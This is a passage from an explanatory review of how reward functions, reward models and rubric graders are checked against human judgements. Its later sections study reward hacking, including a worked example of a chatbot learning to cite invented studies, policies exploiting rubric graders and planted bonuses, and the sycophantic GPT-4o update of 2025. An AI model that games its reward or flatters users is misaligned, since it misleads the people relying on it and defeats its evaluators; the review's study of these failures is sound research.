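These figures leave out recruitment, instructions, software and discarded answers. They may also underestimate how long the work takes. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports paying workers $1.45 for 20 choices, which were expected to take ten minutes. The choices took 26.1 minutes on average, so workers earned $3.33 an hour instead of the planned $8.70. Paying the planned wage would have raised the cost from 7 cents a choice to 19.

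Even so, human judgements can be much cheaper than the training they might save. Fully training GT Sophy, the expert-designed racing agent used as a benchmark in the Gran Turismo study, takes about ten days on a high-end GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

An engineer with a fixed budget must also decide whether to collect one judgement on many pairs or several on fewer. Suppose a reward function is right 90% of the time, and people are wrong 25% of the time. After correcting for label errors, 300 pairs judged once estimate the reward function's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Taking the majority of three judgements on 100 pairs estimates it to within about 12. Single judgements are slightly better here, but the engineer needs some repeated judgements to estimate the error rate. Several judgements per pair are also better for a short list of cases that every reward function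 must get right, because each label matters there.

### Model judges as a cheap substitute

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that a human preference costs about $1.30, based on crowd workers' pay in an earlier project. A synthetic preference cost 1 to 2 cents, which covered one language model writing the conversation and another judging the two replies 32 times. The study was about buying training data, but a similar price gap makes model judges attractive for evaluation.

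Model judges can agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. Banerjee and colleagues checked the model that scored their results against two of the researchers. On helpfulness, the model agreed with the two researchers on 72% and 76% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 80%. On summaries, the figures were 78% and 66% for the model and 60% between the researchers. Each figure comes from 50 comparisons, so the margins of error are 11 to 14 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues did not report this check for the other model, which labelled the training data.

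For trajectories, how often a model agrees with people depends on the input it is given. In the Gran Turismo study, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of agents from video and agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. The vision-language model, GPT-4.1, agreed with them 74.1% of the time when given both video and recorded data such as the car's movements, 71.5% with the data alone, and 63.0% with video alone. Current models may do better. *R2S-Eval* (2026) also uses a vision-language model to compare videos, in its case of robots doing the same task from the same starting position.

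Adding model judges helps much less than adding people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to label the relationship between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, they compared the spread of the models' answers with that of a large group of people. On three tasks, the 32 models came about as close to the large group as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. Averaging the models left between 34% and 44% of the variation in a typical model's errors, compared with the roughly 3% that would have remained if their errors had been independent.

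Extrapolation suggests that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four people. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes slightly raised the panel's accuracy. The tasks had fixed categories, so the numbers may differ for preferences about behaviour.

A model judge's answers can also shift with its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge worked examples before asking it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to as much as 29.5 points above the human consensus. An equal bias towards rejection had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual items, so the paper recommends checking the judge against people for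 each new kind of material. It did not test judges that compare pairs.

### How much human checking a model judge needs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that human labels are essential for correcting a model judge's bias. One correction method, prediction-powered inference, has the judge label every pair and people label a random sample. Suppose a reward function agrees with the judge on 80% of 10,000 pairs. On the 200 pairs that people also labelled, it agrees with the judge on 81% and with the people on 74%. The judge's labels therefore overstate agreement by about 7 points, and subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

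Whether this improves on the 200 human labels alone depends on d, the share of pairs on which the model and the people disagree. The variance of the human-only estimate is a(1 − a)/200, where a is the reward function's agreement with people. The variance of the corrected estimate is roughly d/200. If a is 74%, a(1 − a) is 0.19. A model that matches people on 90% of pairs has a d of 0.10, so using it improves precision about as much as doubling the number of human labels. A model that matches them on 74% of pairs, as in Gran Turismo, has a d of 0.26 and makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Giving the model's labels less weight avoids this loss, but the gain in precision is then small.

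Part of that 26% comes from inconsistent people and not from the model, but the method is still unsuitable for estimating agreement with human answers, because a large number of cheap labels can't make up for a judge that often differs from the people it replaces.

The Gran Turismo study also shows that a little human input can matter a lot. In the full system, a person commented on one agent per round for four rounds, and all ten runs produced a final agent that kept its collisions and time off the track within the limits set by GT Sophy. Three of the ten agents also finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten runs produced an agent within those limits.

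Model judges are more useful for choosing which items people should judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* describes methods that send people the items on which a model's labels are least certain, then reweight the answers to correct for the uneven selection. For example, if an item had a 20% chance of going to a person, that person's answer counts five times.

A model's ratings can also help decide how many people should judge each item. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which collected preferences about written and spoken replies, one person's rating matched the whole panel's favourite 76–78% of the time when a model's ratings of the replies were far apart, but only 49–52% of the time when they were close. Using two raters instead of three when the model's ratings were far apart cut the cost of those items by about a third, and people still made every final judgement.

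## Checking learned reward models and rubrics against human labels

For a language model, one reply is usually the whole trajectory, so a reward model's score for the reply is also the return. To test the reward model, an engineer takes a prompt with two replies, one of which a person or panel preferred, and checks whether the preferred reply scores higher. Both replies start from the same prompt, which a fair comparison of returns requires. The test can't show whether scores for different prompts are comparable, because adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt wouldn't change any of the comparisons.

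A reward model's *ranking accuracy* is the share of test items it gets right. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it as the primary metric for reward models used in RLHF. With two replies per prompt, ranking accuracy is the same as the agreement rate. With more than two, the model gets an item right only if it scores the preferred reply above all the others. The metric is popular partly because it needs only preference labels, which people can supply without writing down the true reward.

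### How the main benchmarks are built

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, was the first public benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected reply, and the rejected reply often has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or a false statement.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Outside the "ties" category, each prompt has one correct reply and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first in the paper with an average of 84.1%.

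| Category | Prompts | How the researchers settled the right answer | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked each reply, then a person reviewed it | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7% |
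| Focus | 495 | A language model altered the prompt to produce off-topic replies | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2% |

The ties category covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a bigger gap between right and wrong than among the right answers. If red scores 5, green 2.5 and brown 2, the order is correct, but a language model trained on these scores would learn to say red every time.

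No crowd of users voted on these replies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did use votes, and kept them apart from correctness. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts:

- **Human choices.** This part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one.
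- **Correct answers.** This part has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and the researchers usually dropped prompts that it got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

In the second part, each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same language model, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the style of a better chatbot.

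### Human choices, correct answers and model labels

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that using correctness labels means assuming an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That is reasonable for mathematics or code, but the labels don't capture differences between correct replies, such as clarity or tone. Votes reflect those differences, along with voters' mistakes and any bias towards long or confident answers. Votes and correctness labels can therefore conflict. A simple baseline that favours longer replies picked the correct answer only 46% of the time on average and 31% of the time for code, so a reward model that learned from votes to favour length would score worse against correctness labels.

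Some benchmarks take their labels from language models. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one model labelled 2,400 replies and three others labelled the same replies again. The four agreed on 94.2% of labels for correctness, a kappa of 0.77. For faithfulness they agreed on 84.3%, but chance alone would produce 74.7%, so kappa was only 0.38. Relabelling reversed the final preference in just 1.2% of pairs. But this check compares the models only with each other, and they may share mistakes that a lawyer would catch.

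Reward models now score very high on some correctness benchmarks. RM-Bench, which tests how well reward models judge correctness despite differences in style, has easy, normal and hard levels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9% on the easy level and 42.1% on the hard level, which is worse than guessing. The best model, a newer one from the same series trained with 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6% and 93.5% on those levels and averaged 96.0% over all three.

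The 84.1% on RewardBench 2 dates from mid-2025, so newer models may score higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that existing reward models score around 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop probably comes from the format, which requires the correct reply to outscore three wrong ones. A reward model that ranks the correct reply above each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

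A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between reward models. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on six qualities separately, training a small classifier to predict each quality from a model's internal representation of a reply. Two reward models scored 71.1% and 71.7% on helpfulness but 90.9% and 54.5% on harmlessness. This method shows what information a reward model contains, though the model's final score may not use all of it.

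### Why 100% agreement with one person is the wrong target

The best 2024 result on PPE's human votes was 68.6%, from several language-model judges combined. The comparable figure on RM-Bench is 96%, but errors in the human votes keep the highest possible score on PPE well below 100%. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied an error rate of about 20%, so a perfect reward function would score about 80% on such labels. The limit may differ for Chatbot Arena, whose users judged other material.

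Differences in taste lower the limit further. Suppose 70% of users want a brief answer to some question and 30% want a detailed one. A reward model that gives each reply a single score ranks the same reply higher for every user, so it can't match more than 70% of their choices even if nobody makes a mistake. If a reward model matched nearly all of one annotator's choices, it would probably have learned tastes that other users don't share, or been trained on the test answers.

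A better target is the rate at which a second person agrees with the same labels, but PPE can't supply it because each pair has only one vote. The votes can instead be pooled to check how the judges rank whole chatbots. The judges that matched 68.6% of individual votes ranked the 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, so much of the disagreement averages out over thousands of votes. But pooling also averages out the judges' own random mistakes, which still matter in training because it depends on the scores of individual replies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that even high accuracy on individual pairs does not by itself predict effective training.

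### How a rubric reward works

For a request such as medical advice, a program usually can't check the answer, and a single score doesn't show why one reply beat another. A rubric reward breaks the judgement into parts:

1. An expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for the prompt. Each has a weight, which is negative for things the reply should avoid.
2. The language model in training writes a reply.
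3. Another model, the *grader*, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. A program combines the verdicts:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a user writes that they have had chest pain for an hour:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 | No | Yes |
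| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests that the pain is probably harmless | −4 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Reply A wins because B loses points for false reassurance. If the grader misses the reassurance, B scores 1.0 and wins. One precaution is to run the grader several times and average its verdicts, as *RAR²* (2026) does. If the grader detects the reassurance in three runs out of five, the average verdict is 0.6 and B's reward is (10 − 2.4)/10 = 0.76, which still beats A.

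A grader can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, as in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026). *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for agents that operate software tools. A language model writes yes-or-no criteria about the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the safety of its response and its helpfulness. Programs check almost all of these, for example by looking for a required tool in the record of the agent's actions. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty for its whole category, however many other criteria the agent meets.

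Programs apply such criteria consistently, but the criteria can still be wrong. An expert who disagrees with a rubric reward may object to the rubric's criteria or to how the grader interpreted them, and these problems need separate checks.

### Do the criteria capture what experts want?

An engineer can test the criteria by having experts choose between whole replies without seeing the rubric. Other experts then apply the rubric by hand, which rules out mistakes by the grader. If doctors prefer reply B in the example, the weight of −4 may be too harsh, or the rubric may be missing something they value.

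Criteria written by experts can still be unsuitable for some replies. *RAR²*, a paper from Tencent and three universities, uses HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and PRBench, where experts in finance and law wrote them. On PRBench, the researchers asked experts to review individual *items*, each of which is one criterion applied to one reply. The experts ruled that 12.6% to 14.6% of items should not count towards the reward for that reply.

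The same researchers had experts compare two trained models blind, without rubric scores. The first model was trained on every criterion, and the second with unreliable criteria filtered out. Experts preferred the second model's reply to 72 of 100 health questions and the first model's to 9, with 19 ties. On PRBench, they preferred the second model by 79 to 18. The second model also scored higher on the full HealthBench rubrics, with 49.7% against 46.2%. Expert preferences and rubric scores therefore agree on which model is better overall, but these results don't show how often they agree on individual questions.

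### Does the grader apply the criteria as experts would?

For this check, the experts and the grader judge the same items. In *RAR²*, two experts labelled each item pass or fail independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The kappa values below are calculated from the paper's figures for PRBench:

| Grader | Agreement with final expert label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.2% | 0.41 |
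| Hy4 preview | 75.4% | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.6% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | 0.63 |

The experts failed 62–64% of the items, so a grader that failed everything would have scored within about ten points of gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, the reported figures imply that the same four graders scored from roughly 70% to the mid or high 80s.

Whether 83% is good depends on how well the experts agree with each other. Suppose the two experts gave the same label to 80% of items. Both would match the final label on those items, and one of them would match it on each of the rest, so each expert would match it on 90% of items on average. Claude Opus 5 matched the final label on 83%, so it would be worse than a single expert, even though 83% is higher than the experts' 80% agreement with each other. Where experts disagree widely, as the psychiatrists did when rating replies about suicide, the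 final label may itself depend on which experts took part.

A grader can also give different verdicts when it judges the same reply more than once. *RAR²* ran its grader, gpt-oss-120b, five times on each item during training. More than 40% of the HealthBench criteria were unstable, meaning roughly that the grader's verdicts were split on more than a quarter of the replies. An unstable criterion can give two equally good replies different scores, and the language model then learns from the grader's noise.

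The remedy is to estimate how much of the variation in a criterion's average verdict comes from real differences between replies, using the standard formula for the reliability of an average of several raters. If a single verdict has a reliability of 0.1, the average of five has a reliability of 0.36, so less than half of its variation is real. If a single verdict has a reliability of 0.3, the average reaches 0.68. The filter removes a criterion unless there is at least a 55% probability that half or more of the variation is real, with exceptions for heavily weighted criteria and for cases with too little evidence. Filtering raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%. Removing the same proportion of criteria at random lowered it to 43.1%, so the improvement came from which criteria the filter removed.

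A grader can give consistent verdicts and still disagree with experts. Switching off the randomness in the grader's output made its verdicts more repeatable but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%. In four grading runs on 100 PRBench replies, GPT-6 Astra gave 76% of the replies the same total score every time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5, but Claude agreed with the experts slightly more often.

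*RAR²* also reports that filtering raised every grader's agreement with experts above 95%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. For gpt-oss-120b on PRBench, wrong pass or fail verdicts fell from 27.8% of items to 1.8%, yet the filter removed only 15.1% of items. Even if every removed item had a wrong verdict, wrong verdicts would remain on 12.7% of the original items, so some verdicts or expert labels must also have changed. The share of items that experts passed varied from 36% to 38% between graders, although all four graders judged the same items. If the experts could see the graders' verdicts, this may have inflated agreement. The pre-filtering figures of 72–83% are a safer guide, though the same problem could affect them.

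The choice of grader matters a good deal in training. Liu and colleagues trained one language model on the same medical rubrics with five different graders. Its HealthBench score was 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the grader. Averaging the ratings of two graders gave 0.307, which was between their individual results. Ignoring the replies on which those two disagreed most, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. The study measured disagreement between graders, so it can't show which of them was closest to an expert's judgement.

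### Robot reward models

Reward models for robots often judge videos. The reward model in *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) either rates the progress shown in a video of a task attempt from 1 to 5 or compares the attempt with another. It can also judge answers to questions about what a video shows, which tests its understanding of the scene.

The researchers compared the model's judgements with people's on 1,000 randomly chosen test cases. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.42 for single scores and 0.55 for pairs. RoboReward, an earlier model trained only to give scores, reached 0.38 and 0.49. Agreement with people was weaker for single scores, which many learning algorithms need for each attempt.

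On a larger set of human labels, the new model's progress ratings were wrong by an average of 0.96 points on the five-point scale. If all five ratings were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an average error of 1.2. The model did better at comparing two attempts, agreeing with people on the result (win, lose or tie) 83.2% of the time. As with rubric graders, these figures should be compared with how closely two people agree on the same videos. An average over random cases can also hide a specific weakness, such as Robometer's failure to penalise opening the wrong drawer.

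A model's scores can contradict its own comparisons. In about 20% of the training pairs, GPT-5-mini, which supplied the training labels, gave one attempt the higher score but preferred the other in a direct comparison. The researchers trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four attempts from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to give 1, 3, 3 and 5.

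The correction removes every reversal from the training data. If the comparisons are right, the corrected scores, before rounding, are provably at least as close to the true scores as the original ones were. A model trained on the corrected labels gave scores and comparisons that agreed with each other 71.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on the uncorrected labels.

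## Whether agreement with people predicts behaviour after training

An engineer can test a reward function only on existing behaviour, but training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that was rare or absent in the test. If the reward function is wrong about that behaviour, the result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy scores highly under the reward function but behaves badly by the standard the reward was meant to express. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour after training.

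### A bad policy from a reward model with 99% agreement

Suppose a chatbot answers health questions. About half of its replies are good and half are mediocre, but one in 400 cites a study that doesn't exist. To users, a good reply is worth 1, a mediocre one 0 and one with an invented study −2. The reward model scores the good and mediocre replies correctly, but it gives 3 to any reply with an invented study, because citations usually came with good replies in its training data. It therefore makes mistakes only on pairs that include an invented study, so it agrees with people on 99% of random pairs of unequal quality.

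Engineers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under such a penalty, as *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy reweights the original replies exponentially:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets training change the probabilities more. With β = 0.5, the weight of a good reply grows by a factor of e², or about 7, and the weight of an invented study by e⁶, or about 403. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the new probabilities.

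| | Replies with an invented study | Average reward | Average value to users | Agreement with people on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 99% |
| β = 1 | 2.6% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 88% |
| β = 0.5 | 19% | 1.29 | 0.32 | 30% |
| β = 0.25 | 94% | 2.87 | −1.81 | 0.1% |

The average reward rises steadily during training, while the value to users rises at first and then collapses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this pattern as common. The paper derives a rule for when to stop training, given a limit on how far the reward function could be from the true one. Stopping early is safe but can give up real improvement.

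With no penalty, the best policy cites an invented study in every reply. A better test result would offer little protection. If only one reply in 40,000 had an invented study, agreement would be 99.99%, but invented studies would still outnumber good replies once β fell below 0.20, compared with 0.38 in the original example. The policy that maximises the reward model's score can therefore be the worst one available even when test error is arbitrarily close to zero.

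### What the theory proves

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A reward function that gives 1 only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Giving 1 each for the attic and the bedroom seems safe. The robot might ignore the kitchen, but any choice of rooms with a higher reward than another is worth at least as much to the owner.

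That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The owner gets 1.9 clean rooms on average, but the robot earns an average reward of only 0.9. Cleaning just the attic every time earns 1, so the reward function ranks that policy higher even though the owner gets only one clean room.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies can involve chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values every policy equally. The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when the agent can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. Two reward functions that never conflict share a best policy and a worst one. Under each reward function, any other policy is worth exactly as much as some mixture of these two. If one reward function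 values a policy like a 60% chance of the best policy and the other values it like a 40% chance, a 50% mixture ranks below that policy under the first and above it under the second, so the pair is hackable. The pair avoids this only if the percentages match for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies that score close to the maximum. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where a simplified reward function can be safe. An engineer choosing among ten existing policies is therefore in a better position than one training a new policy.

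The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misordered pair of policies makes a reward function hackable, even if the agent would never find either policy or the difference between them is trivial. A hackable reward function won't necessarily be hacked, and they note that in practice engineers had usually been able to avoid serious hacking with some care. The theorem shows that the reward function alone can't guarantee that hacking won't happen.

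Other results concern how much harm to expect. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves an upper bound that multiplies the reward model's error on its own training data by a factor for how far the policy has moved from that data. In the chatbot example, invented studies are about 78 times as common at β = 0.5 as before training, so a mistake about them matters far more than it did in the test. Because this is an upper bound, the actual harm may be smaller.

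*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't be right about everything. The version of the model that best fits the original policy's replies is generally not the one that best fits the trained policy's replies, so training may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons of the original replies.

### Errors that do no harm

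A serious counterargument is that real algorithms learn from what the policy already does instead of jumping straight to the highest-scoring behaviour, so they may never encounter the reward function's mistakes about things the policy almost never does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves a version of this for simplified policies. If the reward function is wrong only about sufficiently rare replies, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. But the longer the training, the rarer those replies must be, by an exponentially growing factor.

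Some errors in a reward function even help training. The same paper simulates a policy with one excellent reply worth 1, a decent one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the decent reply is much more common than the excellent one at the start, training on the true values makes the policy settle on the decent reply for a long time. If the decent reply is wrongly scored at −1, the policy learns the excellent reply sooner, even though an agreement test would count that score as an error.

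The researchers trained a language model on requests with two requirements and gave partial credit, half a point for each requirement met. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. Giving a point only when the model met both requirements could teach it both. An agreement rate can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a reward function will work in training, depending on the starting policy.

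### How well do test scores predict training results?

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also trained four language models on each of 13 reward models and measured how much the replies improved, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The paper tested a modified accuracy that does not penalise a wrong ranking when the rejected reply scores below the policy's current average, since training will steer away from such a reply anyway. This usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with improvement, and some correlations were negative.

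One explanation, from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is that a reward model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The paper studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two replies. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the reply's bulleted list makes it easier to read. A policy trained on such judgements may learn to write bulleted lists.

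In one study, two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each then supplied the rewards for training the same smaller language model. The rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, code and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference reasons in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

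Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score, the share of items on which both the choice and the reasons are right. They correlated each score with average results after training. The last two columns below repeat the calculation from the paper's figures without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Choice only | Choice and reasons | Choice only, without RRM-32B | Choice and reasons, without RRM-32B |
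|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the large gap comes from one reward model. Without it, ordinary accuracy predicts results fairly well, and the stricter score is only moderately better. The finding is still useful because engineers want to catch reward models that test well and train badly. But the study covered about seven reward models, and the researchers had trained four of them. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each reward model's reasons matched them.

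The stricter score did prove useful as a training target. Language models trained with reward models that had learned to get both the choice and the reasons right averaged 59.7 and 61.7 across the tests, depending on the size of the reward model. When the reward models were trained on the choice alone, the averages were 57.6 and 59.4.

A benchmark may predict better if it resembles the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both replies are of high general quality but only one meets a particular user's needs. It ranks six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, then by results when they are used to pick one of 16 replies from a language model (*best-of-16*) and to train the language model.

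The rank correlation was 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But with only six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.257 about a third of the time and 0.371 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor mostly because it scored 0.918 and 0.927 on a different measure, NDCG, which gives more weight to getting the top of the ranking right. NDCG is easier to score well on, since the earlier benchmarks reached 0.66 to 0.70 with almost no rank correlation. The new benchmark also had an advantage, because the model that judged the final replies used the same user-specific criteria that had defined the right answers in the test.

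None of these studies used people to judge the trained models. Together, they suggest that accuracy can identify poor reward models but is little help in choosing which of several good ones to train on.

### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

Rubric rewards were supposed to make hacking harder, but training can still exploit the grader or the criteria themselves.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and scientific questions and checked its replies with three stronger models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini was one of the training graders. On replies from the untrained model, it agreed with the majority of the three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly passed only 10%.

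During training, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had just started to pass. In medicine, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new passes at the first check and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. The grader's common mistakes included passing a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the language model's performance peaked partway through, and it then lost a quarter of its improvement.

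A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the three models on 92% of criteria before training. It still gave undeserved passes, but their share of new passes stayed within 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Grader accuracy before training was therefore informative, although the weak grader's 83% agreement was little help in predicting what happened during training.

Even with the better grader, whether the trained model was preferred depended on the rubric. The three stronger models preferred its medical replies on 85.8% of prompts when they judged using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics gave about 90% of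 the weight to things a reply should include and less than 9% to things it should get right or avoid. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing facts that belong in it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Under a sum, a reply that misses the crucial decision can make up the lost points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics. Its score on the detailed HealthBench rubrics, the kind it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

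They then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if the reply met every criterion in it, and gave each group a condition that would void it, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, while the rubric score rose to 35.0. This was clearly better than adding up the criteria, but the untrained model still did much better on the physicians' criteria. A language model applied those criteria, so clinicians might have judged the replies differently. The problem also varied by subject. In writing, judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred the trained model.

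Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in the grader, whereas in the earlier experiments nobody knew in advance what the grader would get wrong. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the grader's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the rewarded feature, and the score without the bonus fell or stopped improving. A model trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus.

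In the settings where the policy found the bonus, it took between 68 and 478 training steps to do so. It found the bonus sooner when the feature tended to appear in good replies, because training then reinforced both together. In the two settings where the policy never found the bonus, Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare at the start. That explanation fits the theory that errors about very rare replies can be harmless, at least for a while.

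### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback three days later.

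OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

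Most of the evidence before release favoured the update. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and people seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

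OpenAI published no agreement rates and presents its account of the causes as an early assessment. The case still shows a limit of evaluating reward functions by their agreement with people. The users in the A/B test judged the new model's real behaviour, so a lack of fresh data can't be the full explanation. They liked individual replies from a model whose overall effect was harmful. A reward function that predicted their reactions perfectly would probably have favoured the same update.

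OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models earlier and give expert testers more say. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

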